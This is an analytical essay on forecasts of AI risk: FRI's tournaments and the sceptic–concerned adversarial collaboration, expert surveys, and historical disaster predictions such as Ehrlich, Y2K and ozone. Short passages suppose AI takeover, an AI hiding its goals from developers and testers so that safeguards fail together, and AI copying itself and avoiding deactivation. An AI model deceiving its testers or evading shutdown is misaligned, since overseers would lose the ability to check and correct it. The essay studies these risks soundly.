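John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2017) that rulers who needed ordinary people to fight often gave them political rights in return. They draw on cases from ancient Athens to the twentieth century. Athens relied on poor citizens to row its warships, and those citizens could vote. Rulers who mainly needed money, by contrast, could make a deal with the rich and ignore everyone else. Swedish campaigners had the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". Sweden adopted general conscription in 1901 and gave almost all men the vote in 1909. In Britain, about four in ten men still couldn't vote when conscription began in 1916, and in 1918 Parliament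 enfranchised nearly all of them, along with most women over 30. In 1917, shortly before an election about conscription, Canada's government gave the vote to female relatives of soldiers and took it away from conscientious objectors.

The most careful statistical work on what ordinary people gained from mass war is about taxes rather than voting rights. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* (2016) compares tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. Rates on the highest incomes rose most in countries that raised mass armies, while extending the vote made much less difference by itself. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage argue that when the state conscripted poor men to fight, people thought it fair to tax the rich more heavily in return.

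The link between armies and votes has many exceptions:

- Prussia had general conscription from 1814, but its largest assembly used a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918.
- Japan began conscription in 1873 and waited until 1925 to give all men the vote.
- Britain greatly widened the male vote in 1867 and 1884 without conscripting anyone, and New Zealand enfranchised women in 1893 with no great war in sight.
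- More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, but most of those in the South couldn't vote until the 1960s.
- The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history and held elections with one candidate.

Other causes coincided with the armies. The First World War brought down several monarchies, and the Russian Revolution frightened the remaining monarchs. In a 2009 history of voting rights, the political scientist Adam Przeworski found that poorer men mostly won the vote where elites feared revolution, while women mostly won it when parties expected to gain from their support. The threat of revolution is still a kind of bargaining power, so his finding doesn't contradict the dependence argument. But it suggests that the ability to cause trouble mattered more than usefulness, and an army gives men both because it needs them and trains them to use weapons.

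The decline of mass armies is more relevant to AI. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made huge armies practical by moving and feeding them, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. The United States ended its draft in 1973, France called up its last conscripts in 2001, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. Technology had removed one of the main reasons those governments needed ordinary men, but none of them took away anybody's vote.

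That is good evidence that rights can outlast the need that helped create them. But top tax rates fell sharply in most rich countries from the 1970s. Scheve and Stasavage think the end of mass war was part of the reason, though economists give other explanations, including competition between countries for investment. People may keep the vote but gain less from using it. These governments also still needed workers and taxpayers, and AI could reduce that need.

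### How much four chosen cases can carry

People who already had a view about AI made these comparisons famous, which makes them weaker evidence than cases picked at random. Suppose a historical case has a two-thirds chance of fitting the dependence argument if the argument is right and a one-third chance if it is wrong (the numbers are invented). If four independent cases were picked at random and all fitted, they would multiply the odds in the argument's favour by 16. Now suppose an advocate goes through 20 cases and presents four that fit. Even if the argument were wrong, she would have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least four. Her examples should therefore multiply the odds by only about 1.06.

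An optimist could cite pensioners in rich countries, or pet cats, which mostly do no work and get better medical care than many people in history did. A pessimist could cite peoples conquered by better-armed empires. Farmed animals are a difficult example for both, because people need them and still treat most of them badly.

There are also fewer independent cases than the sample sizes suggest. The oil exporters among Haber and Menaldo's 168 countries all sold into one world market, and many of their governments nationalised the industry within a few years of each other. Much of the evidence about soldiers and votes comes from a few years around 1918, when countries copied one another. Even with a perfect estimate of how oil affects politics, we would still be guessing about the effect of AI that replaced workers in every industry.

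A single case can still refute a general rule. Demand for working horses fell as machines improved, so better machines don't always raise demand for those who work alongside them. The French kept their rights after conscription ended, so people don't always lose their rights as soon as the state stops needing them as soldiers. But these cases don't show how often such things happen, so any estimate of the probability that AI will turn out badly has to rest on other evidence.

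## What forecasters expect, and why they disagree

An alternative to historical parallels is to ask people who study AI or have forecast other things well what they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American research group, has done this several times. Many of its participants are superforecasters, generalists who have been unusually accurate on short-run questions, such as whether a government will fall within a year.

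### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of discussion. FRI designed the incentives to encourage accurate forecasts and reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

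The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 percent. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every possible cause of extinction, and the gap was widest for AI. Neither group changed its mind much over months of discussion.

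Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. One participant complained that few of the experts seemed to know much about machine learning, and another noticed that discussion faded over the months. If these criticisms explained the disagreement, a longer argument between better-informed people should have produced more agreement.

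### Eleven against eleven

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that FRI ran in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

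The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. FRI asked the sceptics to read Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined much more narrowly than usual. The definition included extinction and any collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (about 1 percent of its present level) or the population stayed below one million. It didn't include a world in which billions of comfortable people had permanently lost all influence to machines, or one in which most people were miserable. Someone who was sure AI would take over but expected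 it to leave people alive could therefore have given a probability of zero.

The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent during the project, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. At the end, the most worried sceptic said 2 percent and the least worried member of the concerned group said 2.4 percent, so the two groups' estimates still didn't overlap.

Even the small changes in the forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. A fourth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover, which shows that the narrow definition could affect the answers.

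The gap doesn't seem to come mainly from misunderstanding. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The sceptics also took small risks seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of most people dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap of 20 percentage points doesn't measure how far experts in general disagree. The study is more useful for understanding why thoughtful people can argue for two months without converging. It later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

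### Agreement over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer time. The list included extinction caused by AI, whether deliberately, by accident or through human misuse. It also included the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10. The current world average is between 5 and 6. These are the median probabilities that AI would cause at least one of them:

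| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the periods don't add up exactly to the totals.)

The two groups nearly agree about the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) lists among the study's most thought-provoking results that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on this timescale. But the median participant in both groups also thought it more likely than not that AI would cause none of these outcomes in that time.

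The table also shows how much the sceptics' low estimate of risk depends on which outcomes are counted. They thought one of these severe outcomes was about 60 times as likely before 2100 as an existential catastrophe in the narrow sense. The concerned group thought it was less than twice as likely. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about one item, giving a 4 percent chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2 percent.

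Rosenberg and colleagues correctly say that the sceptics spread their risk more evenly over time, but the last period is eight times as long as the one before it. The sceptics' risk per year is about 0.1 percentage points until 2200 and about a quarter of that afterwards, so the sceptics too think the next two centuries will be unusually dangerous.

The groups disagreed most about timing when FRI asked when AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To count, AI would need at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which suggests they thought it less than 50 percent likely ever to happen.

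The difference of 405 years is surprising because both groups thought it roughly 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay after that milestone. The last few percent of tasks might be very hard and very important, as has happened with self-driving cars. Control over physical resources might require much better robots than today's. Societies might also decide not to use the technology widely, which the median sceptic thought 20 percent likely and the median concerned participant 4 percent.

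Some participants, like Karnofsky before them, didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad. The wording covers a hostile takeover, but it might also cover a world in which people leave most decisions to AI advisers that serve them well.

### What a boom would mean

FRI also asked whether world output would grow by more than 15 percent, several times the usual rate, in any year before 2070. The median probability was 43 percent in the concerned group and 2 percent among the sceptics. The lowest forecast in the concerned group, 15 percent, was above the highest among the sceptics, 11.2 percent.

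The participants also disagreed about whether such a boom would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 thought it would make an existential catastrophe by 2100 more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Both groups were split. Among the concerned participants, six thought a boom would lower the risk and five thought it would raise it. Among the sceptics, two thought it would lower the risk, five thought it would raise it, and four thought it would have no effect.

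People who saw a boom as reassuring argued that AI can't produce that much growth unless somebody has worked out how to control it. One concerned participant reasoned that if humanity had lived through such a year, extremely capable AI probably existed and hadn't killed everyone. Those who saw a boom as alarming thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, or that the whole world relied on the same systems. Both interpretations seem reasonable. If growth boomed in the 2030s, optimists and pessimists could each treat it as confirmation of their view, and by FRI's calculations, resolving the boom question would leave the typical pair of opponents further apart.

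### Which claim is extraordinary?

The sceptics began by observing that the world usually changes slowly. New technology tends to take longer to build than its inventors expect, and people then take years to adopt it. Extinction by 2100 would also require a long series of things to go wrong. Somebody would have to build the AI, it would have to acquire a goal that involved killing people, and people would have to fail to stop it in time. Several sceptics said that arguments with this many steps and no experiments to support them usually turn out to be wrong.

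The sceptics also stressed how hard it is to kill everybody. One pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their kitchens but don't hunt down every cockroach on Earth, most of which live nowhere near a house. Violence is also risky and takes a lot of resources, so a clever machine might usually find an easier way to get what it wanted.

Concerned participants replied that extinction could be a side effect of a machine's demand for energy and materials. One of them argued that if a machine had goals so different from ours that it was willing to kill most of humanity, it probably wouldn't care enough about the survivors to spare them.

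The concerned group started from the fate of large mammals after people spread across the world. They thought base rates were little use for AI because different reference classes give such different starting probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

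Humanity's long survival is a weak argument for the sceptics, because for almost all of that time we faced only natural dangers. Their doubts about long chains of reasoning are harder to dismiss, because theories about AI goals have many steps and in 2023 there was little evidence to check them against.

Other research also suggests that such disputes are mostly about causes, not values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitions, facts, causal claims and moral claims. The two sides differed little in their moral values. Their disagreement about jobs was largely about whether theories based on the past still apply, which is also the main dispute over the argument from past progress.

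### Two ways to multiply

One concerned participant noticed that both sides reasoned from long chains of events. Sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplied their probabilities and got a small chance of extinction, a style the participant called "default-success". Concerned people did the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive and got a small chance of survival, which the participant called "default-failure".

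An example with invented numbers shows how much the two methods' results can differ. Suppose there are three safeguards against a dangerous AI. Its developers try to give it harmless goals, testers try to catch any dangerous system before release, and the authorities try to shut down whatever gets through. Each safeguard has a 70 percent chance of working, whatever happens to the other two.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of disaster |
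|---|---|---|
| Disaster happens only if all three fail | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 2.7% |
| Safety requires all three to work | 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) | 65.7% |

The answers in the two rows differ by a factor of 24 because they rest on different assumptions about how the safeguards fit together. The arithmetic is correct in both, and everyone agrees about how good each safeguard is. In the first row, the safeguards back one another up, so disaster happens only if all of them fail. In the second, the failure of any one is enough. People tend to picture the first arrangement when they list the steps to disaster, and the second when they list the steps to safety.

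The first row can understate the chance of disaster even if the safeguards do back one another up, because an AI that hides its goals from its developers may also hide them from testers. Suppose the first safeguard still fails 30 percent of the time, but each of the other two fails 60 percent of the time when the one before it has failed. The chance of disaster is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 11 percent, four times as high as before.

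The number of attempts matters too. If 100 companies and governments each built such a system, and each system had an independent 2.7 percent chance of getting past every safeguard, the chance that at least one did so would be about 94 percent. Some concerned participants had this in mind when they said that somebody would eventually build an AI with a dangerous goal. A sceptic could answer that one escaped system wouldn't end humanity, because people and other AIs would fight back. That resistance would be a fourth safeguard, and the two sides would again disagree about whether it is a backup or a link.

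The reasoning in the second row is also flawed if it depends on every failure being fatal. Developers have released plenty of faulty software that killed no one. Long lists of supposed requirements usually include some that would help but aren't necessary.

So neither way of multiplying is more reliable than the other, and a forecaster who has used one should try the other as a check. With most past technologies, the safeguards backed one another up, as doctors, engineers and Parliament did in Britain's industrial towns. Those who give the changed-conditions reply doubt whether humans will still be able to provide the later safeguards once AI is more capable than they are.

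### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues spent much of the project looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. They wanted questions that would be settled by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the best into forecasting questions. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. In a good crux, the event is reasonably likely and would greatly change the estimated risk of catastrophe, because we learn little from asking about an event that almost certainly won't happen, however alarming it would be.

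The question expected to narrow the groups' disagreement most was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation without human help. The median concerned participant thought this 25 percent likely, and the median sceptic 1 percent. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. Some incidents with AI agents in 2026 are relevant to this question, but it remains open until the end of 2030.

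Even this crux would settle very little of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found no such abilities, Yael would come down to 19.4 percent and Blake would hardly move, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. If METR did find them, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake only to 0.22 percent, widening the gap to about 30 points. The first result is more likely, so on average the gap would shrink, but only by about one point, or 5 percent.

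Part of the reason is that people who are very sure of something can't coherently expect to change their minds much. Someone's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1 percent therefore can't expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent forecast already contributes 0.1 percent to that average.

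Many subjects that dominate public debate turned out not to be cruxes. In both groups, the median participant's forecast did not depend on whether American growth averaged 4 percent a year until 2030, whether AI wrote successful apps and academic articles on its own, or whether the government made testing compulsory. Sceptics worried more about lethal technology and AI that seeks power, while concerned participants worried more about whether anyone had solved alignment. Both groups gave a 5 percent chance that researchers would find a convincing theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. Such a solution would reduce the median concerned forecast from 25 to 2 percent but wouldn't change the median sceptic's.

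For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned group would lower its estimate to 6 percent if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved theirs. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate in that case, but would raise it to 1 percent if superforecasters became much more worried. Participants probably assumed that experts they trust would have good reasons for changing their minds, which is sensible. But it also means that evidence may have to persuade each community separately, and that neither side considers the other's experts a reliable guide.

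### What larger groups of experts expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a far larger survey on similar questions, which AI Impacts ran in late 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues what long-run effects they expected from machines that outperform people at every task. Respondents gave probabilities totaling 100 percent for five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the last.

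About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a probability of at least 5 percent, and most of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least 5 percent. Across all respondents, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent.

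These forecasts are not very reliable. The researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when every occupation would become fully automatable, the median was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted only one year before. Most people invited to take the survey didn't reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

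FRI now runs a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and asks superforecasters many of the same questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. This meant AI that was better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had generally expected slower progress than experts did.

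Even a well-run panel can produce misleading headlines. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the project, objected that FRI had reported probabilities for AI progress scenarios without having asked for them. The reader gave the example of an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55 percent chance of winning, and might even imply that she is almost certain to win. FRI changed the wording in response.

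### How accurate have they been?

Nobody has shown that people can forecast technological change many decades ahead. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about world politics over two years or less. In one large set of tournaments, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock, one of Rosenberg's co-authors, has found that experts can beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question over 25 years, but that they are much less accurate over 25 years than over two. A forecast made in 2023 for 2100 covers 77 years, and several participants in the adversarial collaboration described their numbers as rough guesses.

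Forecasts about what would follow from a hypothetical event may be even less reliable. FRI asked the concerned group twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI killed people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second. After about ten minutes' thought, their median answer was 37 percent. When they had about an hour, it was 17 percent, so the same scenario went from alarming to mildly reassuring. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies wouldn't affect their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of what policymakers were doing.

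The 2022 tournament provides the best check so far. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They covered renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons as well as AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so we can't settle the dispute the easiest way, by siding with the more accurate group.

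On AI, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. In 2022 the median superforecaster thought an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this about a 2 percent chance by then, and experts about 9 percent. Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, FRI wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

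This record weakens the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI capable of causing human extinction. It weakens their other arguments much less, because an AI that solves olympiad problems ten years early could still have harmless goals, and killing everyone would still be hard. The same burst of progress in language models is behind most of the misses, so they are more like one large surprise than several separate failures.

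FRI also found that people who had done better on the questions with known answers were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than people who had done worse. Knowing who was most accurate about 2025 therefore doesn't tell us whose forecast for 2100 to believe.

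## How earlier predictions of technological disaster turned out

Forecasts of technological disaster go back much further than FRI's tournament, and the most famous ones failed. Critics base their strongest inductive argument on this record. Intelligent, well-informed people have often predicted that some new danger would wreck civilisation, believing their case was different from earlier false alarms, and civilisation has survived. Critics conclude that AI researchers who say this time is different are probably wrong too.

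The political scientist Mueller (2026) describes several such predictions in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. After the gas attacks of the First World War, prominent people said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. The Cold War ended about a decade later with almost no fighting. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds pollution, overpopulation and global warming to the list, but concedes that the reasoning behind each prediction needs its own evaluation.

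The prediction about gas shows that a forecast can count as right or wrong depending on how strictly it is scored. The next war killed tens of millions of Europeans, mostly through bombs, bullets and hunger. The forecasters were wrong about the weapon and about the end of civilisation, but they were right if their prediction is read more loosely, as a warning that another war would be a catastrophe.

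### Ehrlich's famines

The best-known failed prediction came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist. His 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb* opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026) lists other forecasts he made in those years, including that American life expectancy would drop to 42 by 1980, when it was actually about 74.

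Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia did kill millions of people over the next two decades. But famines had often killed more than 10 million people a decade until the 1960s, and afterward killed between one and two million a decade, according to Our World in Data figures quoted in Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* warns that all such figures are approximate, but no plausible error would raise them to hundreds of millions. Ehrlich had also called a large rise in global mortality unavoidable. Instead, the annual death rate fell by a third, from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026).

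Ehrlich badly underestimated farming. Plant breeders had developed short, high-yield wheat, and India's harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. As Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* points out, his fears seemed plausible at the time and other scientists shared them. But his defenders can't credit his warning with averting the famine, because Indian farmers were planting the new wheat before the book came out and he had insisted that crash programmes would fail.

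Acting on warnings like Ehrlich's can also do harm, so it is not always the safer choice. Ehrlich wanted governments to limit births "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". In the mid-1970s India sterilised about eight million people in a single year, many of them under pressure from officials. Fear of overpopulation was only one of the reasons for the sterilisations.

### What the bet with Simon settled

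The economist Julian Simon thought shortages would push people to find new supplies and substitutes, making raw materials cheaper. In 1980 he invited Ehrlich to bet on any materials he liked. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 on each, according to the chart site Voronoi. Simon would pay the difference if the $1,000 basket cost more, after inflation, in September 1990 than in September 1980, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less. The basket lost nearly 58 percent of its value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

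Simon took the bigger financial risk. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, if the metals became free, while Simon's possible loss had no limit, so *Better lucky than good* treats the bet as a short sale, in which an investor profits when a price falls.

The result depended heavily on the starting date, though people often cite it as proof that ingenuity beats scarcity. *Luck or Skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) replayed the bet with the same metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 60 of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5 percent. The decade he bet on was among his 15 worst. In 25-year bets, he would have won 59 percent of the time. Even a RealClearMarkets article that calls Ehrlich wicked admits that commodity prices were at a peak in 1980 and that he would have done much better with a bet from 1970 to 1980.

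These results don't prove Ehrlich right either. An earlier analysis, which Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won a bet on the whole twentieth century, and would have won five of its ten decades by large margins. Both findings can be true because, when prices swing, the average gain can overstate the long-run change. If a metal doubles in price in one decade and halves in the next, the average gain is 25 percent, but the price is back where it started. The 98 periods also overlap, so they amount to only about ten separate decades.

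A bigger problem is that metal prices don't measure how well people live. When Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets in 1995, he refused them all because they weren't really about human well-being, according to *Truth Serum*. The same objection applies to the original bet on metals. Ehrlich was badly wrong about famine, and he would have been just as wrong if he had won that bet.

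### The automation scare of the 1960s

A mistaken prediction about automation is much closer to the argument about AI than Ehrlich's was about food. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. They thought it had begun an era as different from the industrial age as the industrial age was from the agricultural one. They expected machines to need less and less human labour, so that jobs could no longer be the main way of distributing income, and they asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

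The committee had statistics to support this. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960, yet unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent. Private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts. The committee expected no significant job creation in the private sector "in coming years" if computers spread through the service industries too. It declined to predict an exact pace.

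Congress had meanwhile ordered an official inquiry by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and blamed unemployment on weak demand. Productivity and the labour force were both growing, so the economy had to grow quickly to keep unemployment level, and in the late 1950s it hadn't. If this was right, more spending should create jobs despite the new machines. Unemployment fell from 5.4 percent to about 4 after tax cuts and other measures that began in early 1964.

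The commission also looked at how fast inventions spread. Its studies suggested that a major discovery could take 14 years to reach the market and perhaps five more to have a large effect on the economy. Almost anything that could transform the economy within ten years should therefore have been visible already, so the commission thought a sharp break in that time was unlikely.

It was right. Private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent, although the Vietnam War helped. Productivity growth, which the committee had expected to rise further, slowed in the 1970s.

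The commission's forecast covered only the next decade, however, and computers could then do very few of the tasks employers paid people for. The forecast's success refutes the claim that machines were already making workers unnecessary in 1964. It is little evidence about an economy in which machines can do nearly everything, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages can keep rising until shortly before that point. The committee had described a way machines could make workers unnecessary, but it mistook figures that had another cause for evidence that this was already happening. Despite their dispute, both groups recommended a minimum income for families.

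### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s some experts warned of failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. The economist Edward Yardeni of Deutsche Bank put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent. By common estimates, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. The world economy then grew by more than 4 percent in 2000.

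A few things did break. A system that processed data from American spy satellites failed on New Year's Eve. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect Down's syndrome screening results.

It is hard to say how much damage the Y2K repairs prevented. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States, but had few problems. This is good evidence that the worst predictions were wrong and that many repairs could have waited until something failed. But both countries depended less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already corrected elsewhere, so their experience doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had made repairs. The bug never threatened civilisation, but the repairs probably prevented many expensive failures.

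### The ozone layer

The strongest case on the other side began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a later reaction and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. This matters because ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

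Nobody had yet measured any damage to the ozone layer, and manufacturers dismissed Molina and Rowland's theory as speculation. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped by more than a third. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds. Molina and Rowland were right about the mechanism, but the forecasts were far too low for Antarctica.

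Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit CFCs and later tightened it into a nearly complete phase-out. Scientists now expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. In 2009 a team led by NASA's Paul Newman simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and people in Washington would have burned after five minutes in the summer sun.

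Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they found affordable substitutes, which made agreement easier. Other correct warnings had much less effect. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning from petrol would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Henderson is one answer to Alan Jacobs's question of whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology.

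### How to score a disaster that didn't happen

Neither the collapse of the ozone layer nor the famines Ehrlich predicted happened, so someone counting only outcomes would treat the two predictions alike. But a predicted disaster can fail to happen either because the danger was not real or because people dealt with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of serious warnings describe a real danger and that people deal successfully with nine out of ten real dangers. Disaster then follows 8 percent of warnings (0.8 × 0.1). If people concluded that the other 92 percent were nonsense and stopped responding to warnings, disaster would follow 80 percent of them.

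The argument that a warning prevented the disaster is easy to abuse, because anyone whose prediction failed can make it. It needs evidence about what would have happened without the warning. The evidence is excellent for ozone, because scientists measured the damage before the Montreal Protocol took effect and then watched chlorine levels fall. It is mixed for the year 2000 problem, and there is hardly any for the famines Ehrlich predicted.

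Nuclear war is the hardest case to judge. Mueller thinks the long peace shows that the international system was stable all along. It may have been, but fear of nuclear war could also have made leaders more careful, and eighty years could have passed without one even if the risk was quite high. He also agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". That is a reason for optimism about AI, but people who have learned to ignore warnings are unlikely to decide to restrain anything.

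### Confidence in peace before 1914

Optimists have also made bad extrapolations. By 1914 Europe's great powers had not fought each other for 43 years, and trade between them had grown enormously. David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford, wrote in 1913 that the great European war would never come, because bankers wouldn't find the money for it. In the spring of 1914 the journalist H. N. Brailsford predicted that the great powers would never fight each other again. World War I began that summer and killed more than 15 million people.

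Norman Angell's bestseller *The Great Illusion* (1910) argued that conquest no longer paid, because the wealth of a modern country consists largely of trade, credit and skilled work, and an invader who tried to seize it would ruin it. Angell thought war was futile but still quite possible as long as governments believed they could profit from it, and he wrote the book to change their minds. Popular accounts usually attribute to him the mistaken claim that war had become impossible.

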